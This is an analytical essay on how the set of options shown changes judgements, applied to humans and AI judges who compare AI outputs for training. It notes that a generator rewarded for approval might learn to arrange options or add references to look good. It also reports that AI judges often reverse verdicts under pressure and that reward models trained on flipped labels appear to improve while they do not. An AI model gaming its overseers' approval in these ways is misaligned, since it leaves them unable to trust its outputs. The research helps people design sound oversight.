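Suppose the hospital can ignore costs, but the plans' benefits depend on the winter. In a mild winter, C works extremely well. In a bad flu winter, the specialists who would write the advice are all on the wards, so C achieves nothing. Evening clinics do moderately well in either winter. Text reminders do best in a flu winter, when more patients cancel and leave slots to fill.

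If the manager can't put a probability on flu, she might try to avoid looking back on a badly missed opportunity. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, define the regret of an option f in a state s, relative to a menu M, as

regret(f, s) = best payoff that any option in M gives in s − payoff of f in s

Someone who follows the minimax regret rule finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option for which this is smallest.

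| Plan | Mild winter | Flu winter | Largest regret with A and B | Largest regret with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 12 | 0 | – | 8 |

With only A and B available, she chooses B, because its largest shortfall is 3 points and A's is 4. Adding C raises the best possible result in a mild winter from 6 to 12. B now falls short by 9 in that winter, while A's largest shortfall is 6, so she chooses A. This breaks the contraction condition, although the payoffs of A and B have not changed.

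If she can put a probability p on a mild winter, the reversal goes away. The expected value of A is 4 + 2p and that of B is 8 − 5p, so A is better when p is above 4/7, with or without C. She can also avoid the reversal without probabilities by using the maximin rule, which compares only the worst results and ranks A above B, 4 to 3, whatever other plans are available. The dependence on C comes from caring about regret. In this example, caring about regret also leads to an odd choice, because no value of p gives A the highest expected value of the three plans. A has a higher expected value than C only when p is below 2/5, and B is better than both in that range.

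A judge who has never seen C can still work out how much unseen options would have to improve the best available results to reverse her verdict. If they raise the best result by x points in a mild winter and y points in a flu winter, A's regrets become x and 4 + y, and B's become 3 + x and y. A overtakes B only if x exceeds y by more than 1 point. Missing plans that would improve the best result equally in both winters therefore don't affect the verdict. A plan like C, which helps much more in one winter than in the other, could mislead her.

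People can also disagree about which options to count. Halpern and Leung allow the menu for measuring regret to be larger than the menu of things the person can still do. The difference between them consists of forgone opportunities, which her earlier actions have ruled out. Their example is a student with an exam in two days. Some invented payoffs show how it works:

| Student's plan | Easy exam | Hard exam |
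|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 5 |
| Play today, study tomorrow | 2 | 2 |
| Play both days | 4 | 1 |

On the first day, the largest regrets are 4, 3 and 4, reading down the table, so she decides to play today and study tomorrow. The next day she can no longer choose to study both days. If she drops that plan from the menu, the best result in a hard exam falls from 5 to 2. The largest regret is then 2 for studying and 1 for playing, so she plays again. If she keeps the plan in the menu, the largest regrets are 3 for studying and 4 for playing, so she studies as she intended.

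Halpern and Leung prove that a regret minimizer who learns nothing new over time avoids such reversals if she keeps counting options that are no longer available, although many people consider it irrational to care about them. If she learns something new, counting them is still necessary but not sufficient. So for an overseer who minimizes regret, throwing away the rejected drafts could change a later decision between the remaining plans.

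### Standards that depend on the comparison

So far, the plans have had fixed effects, and the problem has come from costs or from a rule for handling uncertainty. Temkin thinks that an outcome's goodness can itself depend on the alternatives. The considerations that matter in assessing an outcome may change with the outcomes we compare it to, on what he calls the Essentially Comparative View.

In one of Temkin's examples, ten billion people live at a wellbeing level of 1,000 and can settle another planet with ten billion new people. On a poorer planet, the new people would live at 800, which is still a good life, and trade would raise the existing people to 1,100. On a better but more expensive planet, the same new people would live at 1,100, and the existing people would drop to 800. Temkin evaluates these futures with the Narrow Person-Affecting View. On this view, we should do as well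 as we can for people who will exist whatever we choose, and avoid harming anyone our choice brings into existence. We harm a new person only if that same person would have been better off under another available option.

If the only choice is between staying put and settling the poorer planet, settling is better, because the existing people gain 100 each and the new people have no complaint. Temkin compares the futures two at a time, but his definition also affects the verdict when all three are available. Once the better planet is an option, the new people on the poorer one are 300 below what they could have had. If a harm counts as much as an equal gain, settling the poorer planet is now worse than staying put, even though neither of those two futures has changed.

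Temkin accepts that this view gives implausible answers in some other cases, but he thinks it captures the way many people judge. A reader who agrees with it about the planets has to give up IIA there. *Essentially Comparative Concepts* objects that Temkin's notion treats two separable ideas as one, and that his arguments about equality and utility often fail.

A standard can cause a different problem even if every verdict on a pair is fixed. Suppose the hospital tells its judges to prefer the plan with the shorter wait, unless the waits are less than two weeks apart, in which case they should prefer the cheaper plan. They have three plans to compare:

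- **Plan D** has a wait of 10 weeks and costs £500,000.
- **Plan E** has a wait of 11½ weeks and costs £400,000.
- **Plan F** has a wait of 13 weeks and costs £300,000.

E beats D on cost, F beats E on cost, and D beats F on waiting time. These verdicts don't depend on which other plans are available. But a judge who must choose one of the three will break the contraction condition whichever she picks, because each plan loses to one of the others. Temkin notes in *Reply to Persson* (2014) that this can happen when a principle applies to some pairs of options and not to others, as the hospital's cost rule does.

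The answer matters to anyone who eliminates options in pairs. Temkin describes a car buyer who narrows seven models to one by making six comparisons and discarding the loser each time. This method is safe only if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. Otherwise the buyer may discard a car that is better than the one they choose.

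Temkin argues that carefully considered values might break transitivity too. He asks audiences whether they would prefer a given pain or a slightly milder one that lasted two, three or five times as long. He estimates that over 95% prefer the shorter pain. A similar majority would rather have one extra mosquito bite a month for life, however long they lived, than two years of torture. But a series of slightly milder and much longer pains connects the torture to the mosquito bites, and by the audience's first answer each step makes things worse. If transitivity held, the mosquito bites would therefore be worse than the torture.

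Total utilitarians reply that enough mosquito bites would be worse than the torture. Broome holds that "better than" is transitive because of what the words mean. Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails, but he now says only that one of several very plausible claims must be false, and that he can't decide which. The hospital's cost rule produces a circular ranking no matter who is right about the torture, so an overseer has reason to check whether her own instructions produce one too.

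### Wrong, but still better

Sometimes a new option changes what a person may do without changing which of the old options is better. The philosopher Joe Horton gave the best-known example in "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017). Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, or save one of them and lose both your arms. Most people would say you may do either, and saving the child would be heroic.

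With a third option, you could save both children, again at the cost of your arms. You may still do nothing, because losing your arms is such a large sacrifice. But saving only one child, which was heroic when the only alternative was to do nothing, now seems wrong because you could save the other at no further cost.

Horton noticed that if doing nothing is permissible and saving one child is wrong, then apparently you ought to do nothing rather than save one. That seems absurd, since surely morality shouldn't discourage a person from saving a child just because he refuses to save both. Horton's answer is that your obligation depends on what you are willing to sacrifice. If you are willing to give up your arms for one child, you can't use them as an excuse for leaving the other, so you ought to save both. If you still won't save both, you ought to save one.

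*All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) objects that on this account no sacrifice goes beyond the call of duty, because anyone who makes one was willing to. The paper denies that when one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to take the first rather than the second. In one of its cases, you can save a hundred children by dying painfully in a pit of hot coals, or save them at the same cost and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Saving only the hundred would be wrong. But it would be ridiculous to tell someone who won't save the foot that he must let the hundred children die. Saving only the hundred is still morally better than doing nothing, and he is permitted to do it if he isn't going to do the best thing.

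If that reply is right, "permissible" is menu-dependent in these cases and "better than" is not.

Suppose a version of plan B, at the same cost, also includes phone calls to the patients who can't read text messages. If the manager can have that version, she would find it hard to defend approving B as it stands, but her judgment that B is better than A would still be correct. Whether B meets the eighteen-week rule doesn't depend on other plans either, because the rule sets a fixed limit, but meeting it may not be enough to justify approving B.

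### What a menu gives away

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. One of his examples is a modest guest who won't take the largest slice of cake available. If there are two slices, he takes the smaller. If an even larger slice is added, he takes the one he refused before. His choices violate the contraction condition, but they make sense once we know about his manners.

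A manager who runs one of the clinics might behave the same way. She could refuse the plan that gives her own clinic the most money, but accept it once another plan is added that would give her clinic even more. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. She might be happy to see the money go to her clinic if another manager made the decision.

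In other cases, the menu provides information. Sen imagines someone who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He would learn something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine, and so about what tea there would be like. In an older example, from Luce and Howard Raiffa, the added option makes a rejected one more appealing. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant avoids the steak and chooses a safer dish, then orders the steak when he learns that the kitchen also serves frog's legs, because a kitchen that can cook frog's legs can probably cook a steak.

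AI outputs can carry the same sort of information about one another. Suppose the system's plan C would put the specialists in a building the hospital sold last year. The manager learns from this that the system is using old records. Plan A relies on those records for its evening rooms and plan B doesn't, so she now has a reason to trust A less, which could reverse her verdict even if C is useless as a plan.

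Unlike the spare £300,000, this doesn't conflict with the view that each plan has a fixed value. The evening rooms were either available or not before she read C. Her estimate of A's value changed because she now has better evidence, so a test that penalizes every reversal may penalize good judgement. It will also catch real mistakes, as when a decoy, an option nobody would choose, makes people prefer one of the other two options without telling them anything about the one they prefer. To distinguish good judgement from mistakes, a tester has to ask what the third option revealed about the other two.

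Information from a menu can also mislead. A waiter could mention frog's legs that the kitchen can't cook. If training rewards a generator for getting A approved, the generator might learn to place A beside plans that make its research look careful. The manager would then have more outputs to read and a worse idea of how good A is.

### Describing the options more fully

One reply to nearly all these cases is that the choices only look menu-dependent because we have described the options too briefly. On this view, taking a slice of cake when it is the largest is a different act from taking it when a larger one remains. Saving one child when you could do no more is different from saving one and leaving the other for no reason. If we describe the options fully, the person in each example has chosen between different things, and IIA still holds.

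In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposes that two descriptions pick out different outcomes if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Without a rule like this, the diner who switched from pie to brownies could claim that "pie when there is crème caramel" is a different dessert from "pie", and no choice could ever count as inconsistent. Under Broome's rule, he has to explain why the crème caramel matters.

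Someone must still decide which explanations are good enough. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* examines Broome's argument and concludes that standard decision theory can't do this. The theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the person deciding, so it can't be used to judge whether the description is legitimate. This is close to Sen's conclusion that consistency depends on something outside the choices. Temkin adds that even if redescription rescues transitivity, it creates practical and theoretical problems much like those of giving transitivity up, since a rule about how A, B and C compare is of little use if the options are never the same from one comparison to the next.

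Redescription creates a further problem for an overseer. The full description of plan B might be "text reminders, with £300,000 left over for specialist advice", but she can't write that if she has never heard of specialist advice. Redescription preserves the principle that only the two options matter by including the missing option in the description of one of them. A judge who reads only the system's two plans is therefore comparing incomplete descriptions.

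She can estimate the missing value. If she thinks the £300,000 is equally likely to buy something worth 2 points or 4, it is worth 3 on average, and A and B tie at 10. She hasn't listed any other plans, but her verdict now depends on a belief about them that may be wrong.

### When two options are enough

Whether the pair is enough depends on what the judge wants to know about it:

| What the judge has to decide | Are the two outputs enough? | What else she may need |
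|---|---|---|
| Which translation is more accurate | Yes | Nothing about other translations |
| Which of two equally expensive plans does more good | Usually | Whether the hospital will carry out other plans that affect these two |
| Which plan is the better use of a shared budget | No, if the costs differ | The value of what the spare money would buy |
| Which plan has the smaller maximum regret | No | The best available result in each situation |
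| Whether it is right to approve the better plan | No | Whether another plan would do more good at no extra cost |
| Which plan looks better on the evidence so far | Yes | Other outputs might supply new evidence |

In the rows where comparing the two outputs isn't enough, the judge can often work out how good a missing option would have to be to change the verdict. The manager chose A over B on the assumption that £300,000 would buy less than 3 points of benefit elsewhere. She can be fairly confident if the best other use of the money she can imagine is worth half a point, but she should find out more before she signs if she can easily imagine uses worth 2 or 4 points.

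Two chatbot answers to the same question usually belong near the top of the table, because choosing one rarely rules anything else out. A longer answer takes more of the reader's time, but a judge can allow for that without knowing what the reader would otherwise be doing.

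## How do missing or added alternatives change human judgements?

If the hospital manager changes her mind about plans A and B after seeing plan C, she may have a good reason, such as a better use for the spare money. In experiments, people also change their minds when a new option gives them no good reason to, and they often fail to notice that an important option is missing. Most of these experiments involved shop products, job applicants or cars that wouldn't start, so the effects may be larger or smaller when people judge AI outputs.

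### Seeing one option or two

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered about $27 for the torn one and $19 for the intact one. The order reversed among students who saw only one dictionary, who offered about $20 for the torn one and $24 for the intact one.

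The $4 gap between the groups who saw one dictionary could have been chance (p = 0.1), but the change in the gap when people saw both was very unlikely to be (p < 0.001). In a second experiment, 112 students set salaries for two programmers. One had better grades, and the other had written 70 programs in the required language rather than 10. Students who saw both offered the experienced programmer slightly more, $33,200 against $31,200. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the experienced programmer offered $26,800, and those who saw the one with better grades offered $32,700.

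Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is obviously bad. People who see only one dictionary therefore go by the cover, while those who see both can tell that one has twice as many entries. A judge who scores AI outputs one at a time has the same difficulty. If the manager reads only plan B, she may not know whether filling 300 cancelled slots a month is impressive, but she will notice a spelling mistake.

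A second plan would help her, and so would some idea of what plans usually achieve. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw only one score on an unfamiliar exam, and some also learned the average score or the range.

| What the students knew about the exam | Rating for a score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
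|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst score is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Students with no other information gave the worst and best applicants nearly the same rating. Those who knew the average could tell good scores from bad ones but not from very good ones. Those who knew the range could tell all four scores apart.

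Telling people the usual range of an attribute can also remove a preference reversal. Hsee had 202 students price one or both of two CD changers, one with clearer sound and the other with room for more discs. The students could judge the number of discs, but the sound rating was a distortion percentage that meant little to them. Those who saw both machines offered more for the clearer one ($228 against $204), while those who saw only one offered more if it was the one that held more discs ($256 against $212). When Hsee told other students the usual range of distortion, they offered more for the clearer machine whether they saw one or both.

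This is encouraging for judges who can't see every option, because in these experiments two numbers had much of the same effect as a full list. A developer who wants useful pointwise scores could show judges a very good answer and a very bad one before they start, but someone has to know what a very good answer looks like. If both examples come from a weak system, judges will learn that system's range and may give a mediocre answer 9 out of 10.

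### When a comparison misleads

In some cases, people clearly judge better when they see both options. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw only one of two dinnerware sets, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When they saw both, they preferred the larger set, which makes sense because the owner could throw the broken pieces away.

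Vonasch, Hung and colleagues repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023). They again found that people who saw only one option valued the smaller one more. The differences were 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. They found weaker support for the more obvious result, that people who see both options prefer the larger, as they report in *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025).

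False points in an AI output are often harder to identify than broken pieces in a set of dinnerware. If one answer contains seven more correct points than another but also two false ones, the reader may not know which points to discard, so a judge who prefers the shorter answer may be right.

In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that both ways of judging can go wrong. People who see one option may ignore something important because they can't evaluate it, while people who see two may give too much weight to a difference just because it is easy to see. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2018) discusses the CD changers as an example. Buyers who compare the two machines pay extra for lower distortion, although they will listen to only one at home and most have no idea whether they could hear the difference.

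Sunstein adds that sellers can exploit this by inviting an easy comparison on something that seems important, whether or not it matters in use. The same could happen with AI outputs. A judge comparing an answer that has twelve references with one that has four sees the difference immediately, but a user who receives only one of the answers might not open any of its references. If enough judges reward the longer list, training could teach the generator to add references that users don't need.

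It isn't clear how often comparisons exaggerate differences in this way. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (2021), Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two earlier experiments with 824 online participants. In the first, people who compared selling 80 copies of a book with selling 160 expected a larger difference in happiness than people who considered only one of these outcomes. In the second, on how people would feel after copying lists of pleasant or unpleasant words, the exaggeration did not appear consistently.

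When people's judgements change with the options they see, it is sometimes hard to say which judgement is mistaken. In a 1992 experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, people judged two settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. They could receive $600 while the neighbour got $800, or each could receive $500. When they saw both settlements, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they saw them one at a time, 71% rated the second higher. Comparing the settlements led people to give more weight to the extra $100 and less to equal treatment. An experimenter who used either majority's judgement as the reference label would be taking a position on how much fairness matters.

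### Adding an option that nobody wants

Suppose the manager can't decide between A and B, and the system adds plan D, which is the same as A but costs £50,000 more. D is clearly worse than A, but it isn't clearly worse than B, because it still reaches people who work during the day. Nobody should choose D, and adding it shouldn't make A more attractive.

In the experiments of Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, people chose among products such as cars, restaurants and beers. Huber and colleagues showed that adding a decoy like D can increase the probability that people choose the option that beats it. Researchers call this the attraction effect. It violates a condition called regularity, under which adding an option can never increase the probability of choosing one of the originals:

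P(A from {A, B, D}) ≤ P(A from {A, B})

Luce's condition requires that adding an option leave the ratio between existing options' shares of choices unchanged. Regularity is weaker, requiring only that no existing option's share rise. Adding a copy of plan B breaks Luce's condition because the copy takes more of its share from B than from A, but it doesn't break regularity because A's share doesn't rise. Adding a decoy does raise A's share, so it breaks regularity too.

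The effect depends on the people and the products. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, studied beer, cars and television sets and identified seven variables that explained much of the effect, including how well people knew the type of product, how similar the decoy seemed to the option it was meant to help, and how popular people thought the decoy was. The last suggests that some people treat the set of options as evidence, as the diner did with the frog's legs. If people assume that sellers stock what other customers like, a decoy could give them a reason to change their choice, though perhaps a poor one.

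The effect is also much less general than early work suggested. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that it typically disappears when people experience the product, for example by tasting a drink, or see even one attribute directly, such as a photograph of a hotel room next to its price. Yang and Lynn (2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 clearly succeeded. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that nobody should expect the effect when people fail to notice that the decoy is worse or already have a strong preference. Other researchers have found decoys that help the competing option.

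A decoy may have little effect on a judge who reads two essays, because reading them is probably more like tasting two drinks than comparing numbers in a table. But if a developer gives the manager a table with each plan's cost and expected wait, her task resembles the experiments where decoys have the strongest effect. She could protect herself by comparing A with B before she looks at D.

Adding a third option to the usual pair can also change the preference reversals that Hsee studied, as the first two of the three studies in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) found. Results from experiments with two options may therefore not hold for a judge who sees three or more.

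### Missing options that people overlook

In *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009), Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues tested whether people think about what else their money could buy. They asked people whether they would buy a film for $14.99. When the alternative was described only as not buying it, 75% said they would buy. When the experimenters added what people already knew, that not buying meant keeping the $14.99 for other purchases, only 55% did.

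Later experiments support this result but suggest a smaller effect. A 2023 meta-analysis by Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, covering 39 experiments and about 14,000 participants in total, found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, about half the smallest effect in the original paper. Still, a hospital could print "this leaves £300,000 for other uses" beside plan B at almost no cost. The reminder would prompt the manager to consider other uses, but she would still have to think of specific ones, such as specialist advice, herself.

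People also underestimate what a list leaves out. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of reasons a car might not start. People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch, including one labelled "all other problems." With the full diagram, they put 7.8% of failures there. Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had assigned 39% of failures. The share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but rose only to 14%.

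Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. A decade later, Dubé-Rioux and Russo found it among hospitality managers judging why a restaurant might fail. Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that some people move the missing causes into the branches that remain. Someone who counts an electrical fault under "battery", for example, hasn't forgotten it, so the shortfall overstates how much people overlooked. It is probably still a reason to be wary of asking a judge how likely she is to have missed something. A manager with a tidy list of two plans may be too confident that it includes all the sensible ones.

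### The air conditioner with one hose

People can also be satisfied with a poor option because they don't understand what is wrong with it. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth described a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 on Amazon. Its single hose blew hot air out of the window, and outdoor air then leaked into the house to replace it. A two-hose model avoids this by using outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth found no review that mentioned the leak, and he concluded that companies don't fix problems that buyers don't notice. Similarly, he expected AI systems trained on human approval to learn to do whatever looks good to people.

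Christiano replied that the flaw was smaller than Wentworth implied. Each unit of air that the machine blows out removes heat in proportion to the exhaust temperature minus the indoor temperature. The air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to the outdoor temperature minus the indoor temperature. So

share of cooling lost = (outside − inside) ÷ (exhaust − inside)

With outside air at 90°F, inside air at 80°F and exhaust at 130°F, the air conditioner loses 10/50, or 20%, of its cooling. Christiano estimated the loss in practice at 25 to 30% and thought many buyers reasonably accepted it for a more convenient machine. He also thought people judge an air conditioner mainly by how cool the room feels, which already includes the effect of the leak. Another commenter, Habryka, accepted an estimate of 20 to 30% but thought many buyers were probably misled, because most of the top listings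 used an older rating that ignored the leak.

Wentworth decided to test his own machine with a second hose made of cardboard. In *Preregistration*, he predicted with about 90% confidence that the second hose would increase the temperature difference between outdoors and indoors by at least 50%, and his best guess was that it would double. Christiano expected an increase of 33 to 43%. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* gives the results:

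| Fan speed | Difference with one hose | Difference with two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

Both predictions were wrong. But the room was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors with the machine off, which means much of the difference had nothing to do with the air conditioner. Wentworth then used the room's temperature with the machine off as the baseline. On the high fan setting, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses cooled it by 5.1°F, about twice as much. He told readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he hadn't planned it in advance.

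Other reasonable corrections give different answers. Subtracting 13.1°F from each figure in the table leaves 5.6°F and 9.1°F on high, a ratio of 1.6, and 7.5°F and 9.6°F on low, a ratio of 1.3. (Wentworth's figures differ because they leave out the outdoor temperature, which had fallen by the time he tested the room with the machine off.) The second hose probably helps, but we can't tell from this test by how much.

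It also measured the machine, not the buyers. One happy buyer might never have heard of two-hose models. She may know that her back bedroom stays hot but think all portable machines have this problem, and she might choose differently if the shop put a two-hose model next to hers. Another might know about both types but not realize that her own machine draws in hot air. Seeing a two-hose model wouldn't help her, because it would look like the same thing with more tubing. She would need an explanation or a thermometer to learn the difference. A third might understand all this and still prefer the machine that is easier to set up. One commenter pointed out that even with one hose, Wentworth's room had reached about 66°F on a day in the mid-80s, which is cool enough for most people.

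All three buyers might leave five stars. To distinguish them, a researcher could tell some shoppers about two-hose models, explain the leak to others, do both for a third group, and compare what each group buys. Neither Wentworth nor Christiano ran this experiment, so their dispute about what buyers notice remains open.

The distinction matters for the hospital because the remedies differ. If plan B sends reminders to out-of-date phone numbers, the manager could read plan C and many other plans without discovering the problem.

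### When the rejected answer disappears

A judge can also lose track of an alternative after comparing it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people would notice if someone replaced the AI answer they had chosen with the one they had rejected. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a swap.

Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of the choices, Wu showed them only the answer they had chosen and asked why it was better. Four times per participant, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had preferred an explanation of how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus. The same participant praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, as specific and accurate when it was shown in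 place of the first.

Not all of the remaining 91% of swaps fooled people. In 34.5% of swaps, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered something about it. In 21%, their reasons fitted the swapped answer, and in 35.5% they were too vague to tell. AI models did most of this sorting. Some participants may have noticed a swap and chosen not to mention it, since 40% showed some awareness of the swapping during or after the task.

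The experiment mainly shows that a plausible written reason is weak evidence of why someone made a choice. Wu argues that silent doubts make no difference to developers, who would record the same wrong label either way, but developers don't normally swap the answers, and they record the choice before anyone explains it. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when a coin toss would give 50%, which is a more direct sign that labels are unreliable.

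Wu then tried a similar trick on 15 AI judges, all released in 2025 or earlier. After each judge compared a pair of answers, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer and asked for its reasons. The judges could still read their earlier replies. Across 200 pairs per judge, nine judges accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1 to 33% of the time. When the earlier replies gave only the letter of the chosen answer, without reasons, four judges accepted the claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still almost never accepted it.

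Open pressure changed judges' verdicts much more often. When judges were correctly reminded of their choice but told that the other answer was much better and asked to reconsider, the typical judge gave in 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 judges because a coding error spoiled the test for two others. Some deference may be sensible when two answers are close, but a developer who receives such a verdict mostly learns the opinion of the person who challenged the judge.

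In the last part of the study, Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in a set of 160,800 pairs and trained two small reward models on them. For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at about 33%. The smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, but by 4.5 points with 30%. Reversing the labels on the closest pairs did far more damage than reversing the same number on easy pairs.

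Wu also used these reward models for best-of-n selection, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests. The model trained on 50% reversed labels chose no better than chance, as scored by the model trained on the original labels. This is expected because such labels contain no information about which answer people preferred. But the bad model's scores for its own choices still rose as n increased, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the selection was working.

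These reversals were artificial, and Wu did not measure how many labels choice blindness makes wrong in practice. The number may be small where both answers stay visible, as Wu notes they often do on professional annotation platforms, because a judge can then check which answer she is defending.

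## How reliable are AI judges when they compare outputs?

The hospital's system can write plans faster than the manager can read them, so she may want a second AI model to do most of the comparing. Wu tested how such judges behave when provoked with false reminders. For ordinary use, she needs to know how often the judge picks the better plan, whether it would pick the same one tomorrow, and whether adding a third plan would change its verdict on the first two.

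Most of the judges in the research are older than the models on sale in late 2026. The results below come mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and its GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 families, and from Meta's and Alibaba's openly released models, Llama and Qwen. Newer judges may well be more accurate. In one test of five judges, the newest was the best by a wide margin.

### Right on average, wrong about the pair

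Developers often check an AI judge by having it score many answers and computing the correlation between its scores and the reference labels. Landesberg tested whether a high correlation means that the judge chooses well between answers. GPT-5 scored four answers from large Llama models for each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena requests. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same request.

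These can differ. Suppose the hospital asks for plans on two problems, confusing signs in the car park and long waits at the clinics. Every plan for the signs is decent, and every plan for the waits has serious gaps. A judge that gives all the sign plans a 9 and all the waiting plans a 5 will agree quite well with a panel of experts, but it won't help the hospital choose between A and B.

We can work out how much of GPT-5's correlation was of this unhelpful kind. Each score is the average for its request plus the answer's own deviation from that average, and the overall correlation splits the same way:

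r = r<sub>between</sub> √(b<sub>judge</sub> × b<sub>label</sub>) + r<sub>within</sub> √(w<sub>judge</sub> × w<sub>label</sub>)

Here b is the share of the variance between requests, and w is the share within them. Differences between requests accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the labels. The second term is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. So only about 0.06 of the 0.47 came from telling apart answers to the same request, which is the only part that best-of-n selection can use.

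Landesberg measures the cost with a quantity he calls recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. In an example where the best answer has quality 0.90 and a random pick averages 0.74, a judge with 21% recovery would average about 0.78. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers for 31.6% of requests, compared with 25% by chance.

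He then tried five other judges on 500 of the requests:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a request | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The choice of judge matters a great deal, so the 21% figure does not represent the ability of AI judges in general. But all five judges did worse within a request than overall.

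The labels behind these figures came with the dataset, and Landesberg accepts that they are only proxies for true quality. If the labeling process was biased, a judge with the same bias would look more accurate than it is. His mathematics test had objective labels, and recovery on its 512 problems was still only 30%.

A developer can also make a judge look good by testing it on easy pairs. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each request, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. When GPT-5 gave a decent answer and a bad one different scores, it ranked the decent one higher 98.2% of the time, but it was no better than before at ranking the decent answers against each other. If a filter has removed the system's worst drafts, the manager's A and B are probably a hard pair. In a small trial of this kind, with four answers from one model to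 each of 24 requests, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2.2%.

### What the judge gains from seeing both answers

Ties caused much of GPT-5's trouble. When it scored answers one at a time, two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same request tied. On 99% of requests, at least two answers shared the top score, so the winner had to be picked at random from among them.

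On the 7,000 pairs where Landesberg also asked GPT-5 for a direct comparison, ties fell from about 60% when it scored the answers separately to 3.9% when it compared them. If a coin toss settles every tie, its accuracy rose from about 60.5% to 80.6%. Most of that gain came from breaking ties, since the separate scores were already right in 75.2% of the pairs where they differed.

He also reports the gain as a rise in recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Recovery here is accuracy rescaled to give a coin toss 0 and a perfect judge 100, so the near match between 21.1% and the 21.0% for four answers is a coincidence.

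Five hundred of the pairs matched a decent answer with a deliberately bad one, and GPT-5 got nearly all of those right. These pairs raise its accuracy with both methods but don't explain the gap between the methods. If we assume that it got all 500 right both ways, its accuracy on the other 6,500 pairs was about 57% with separate scores and 79% with comparisons. Among pairs that tied on separate scores, the comparison was right 66.3% of the time when the two answers' labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

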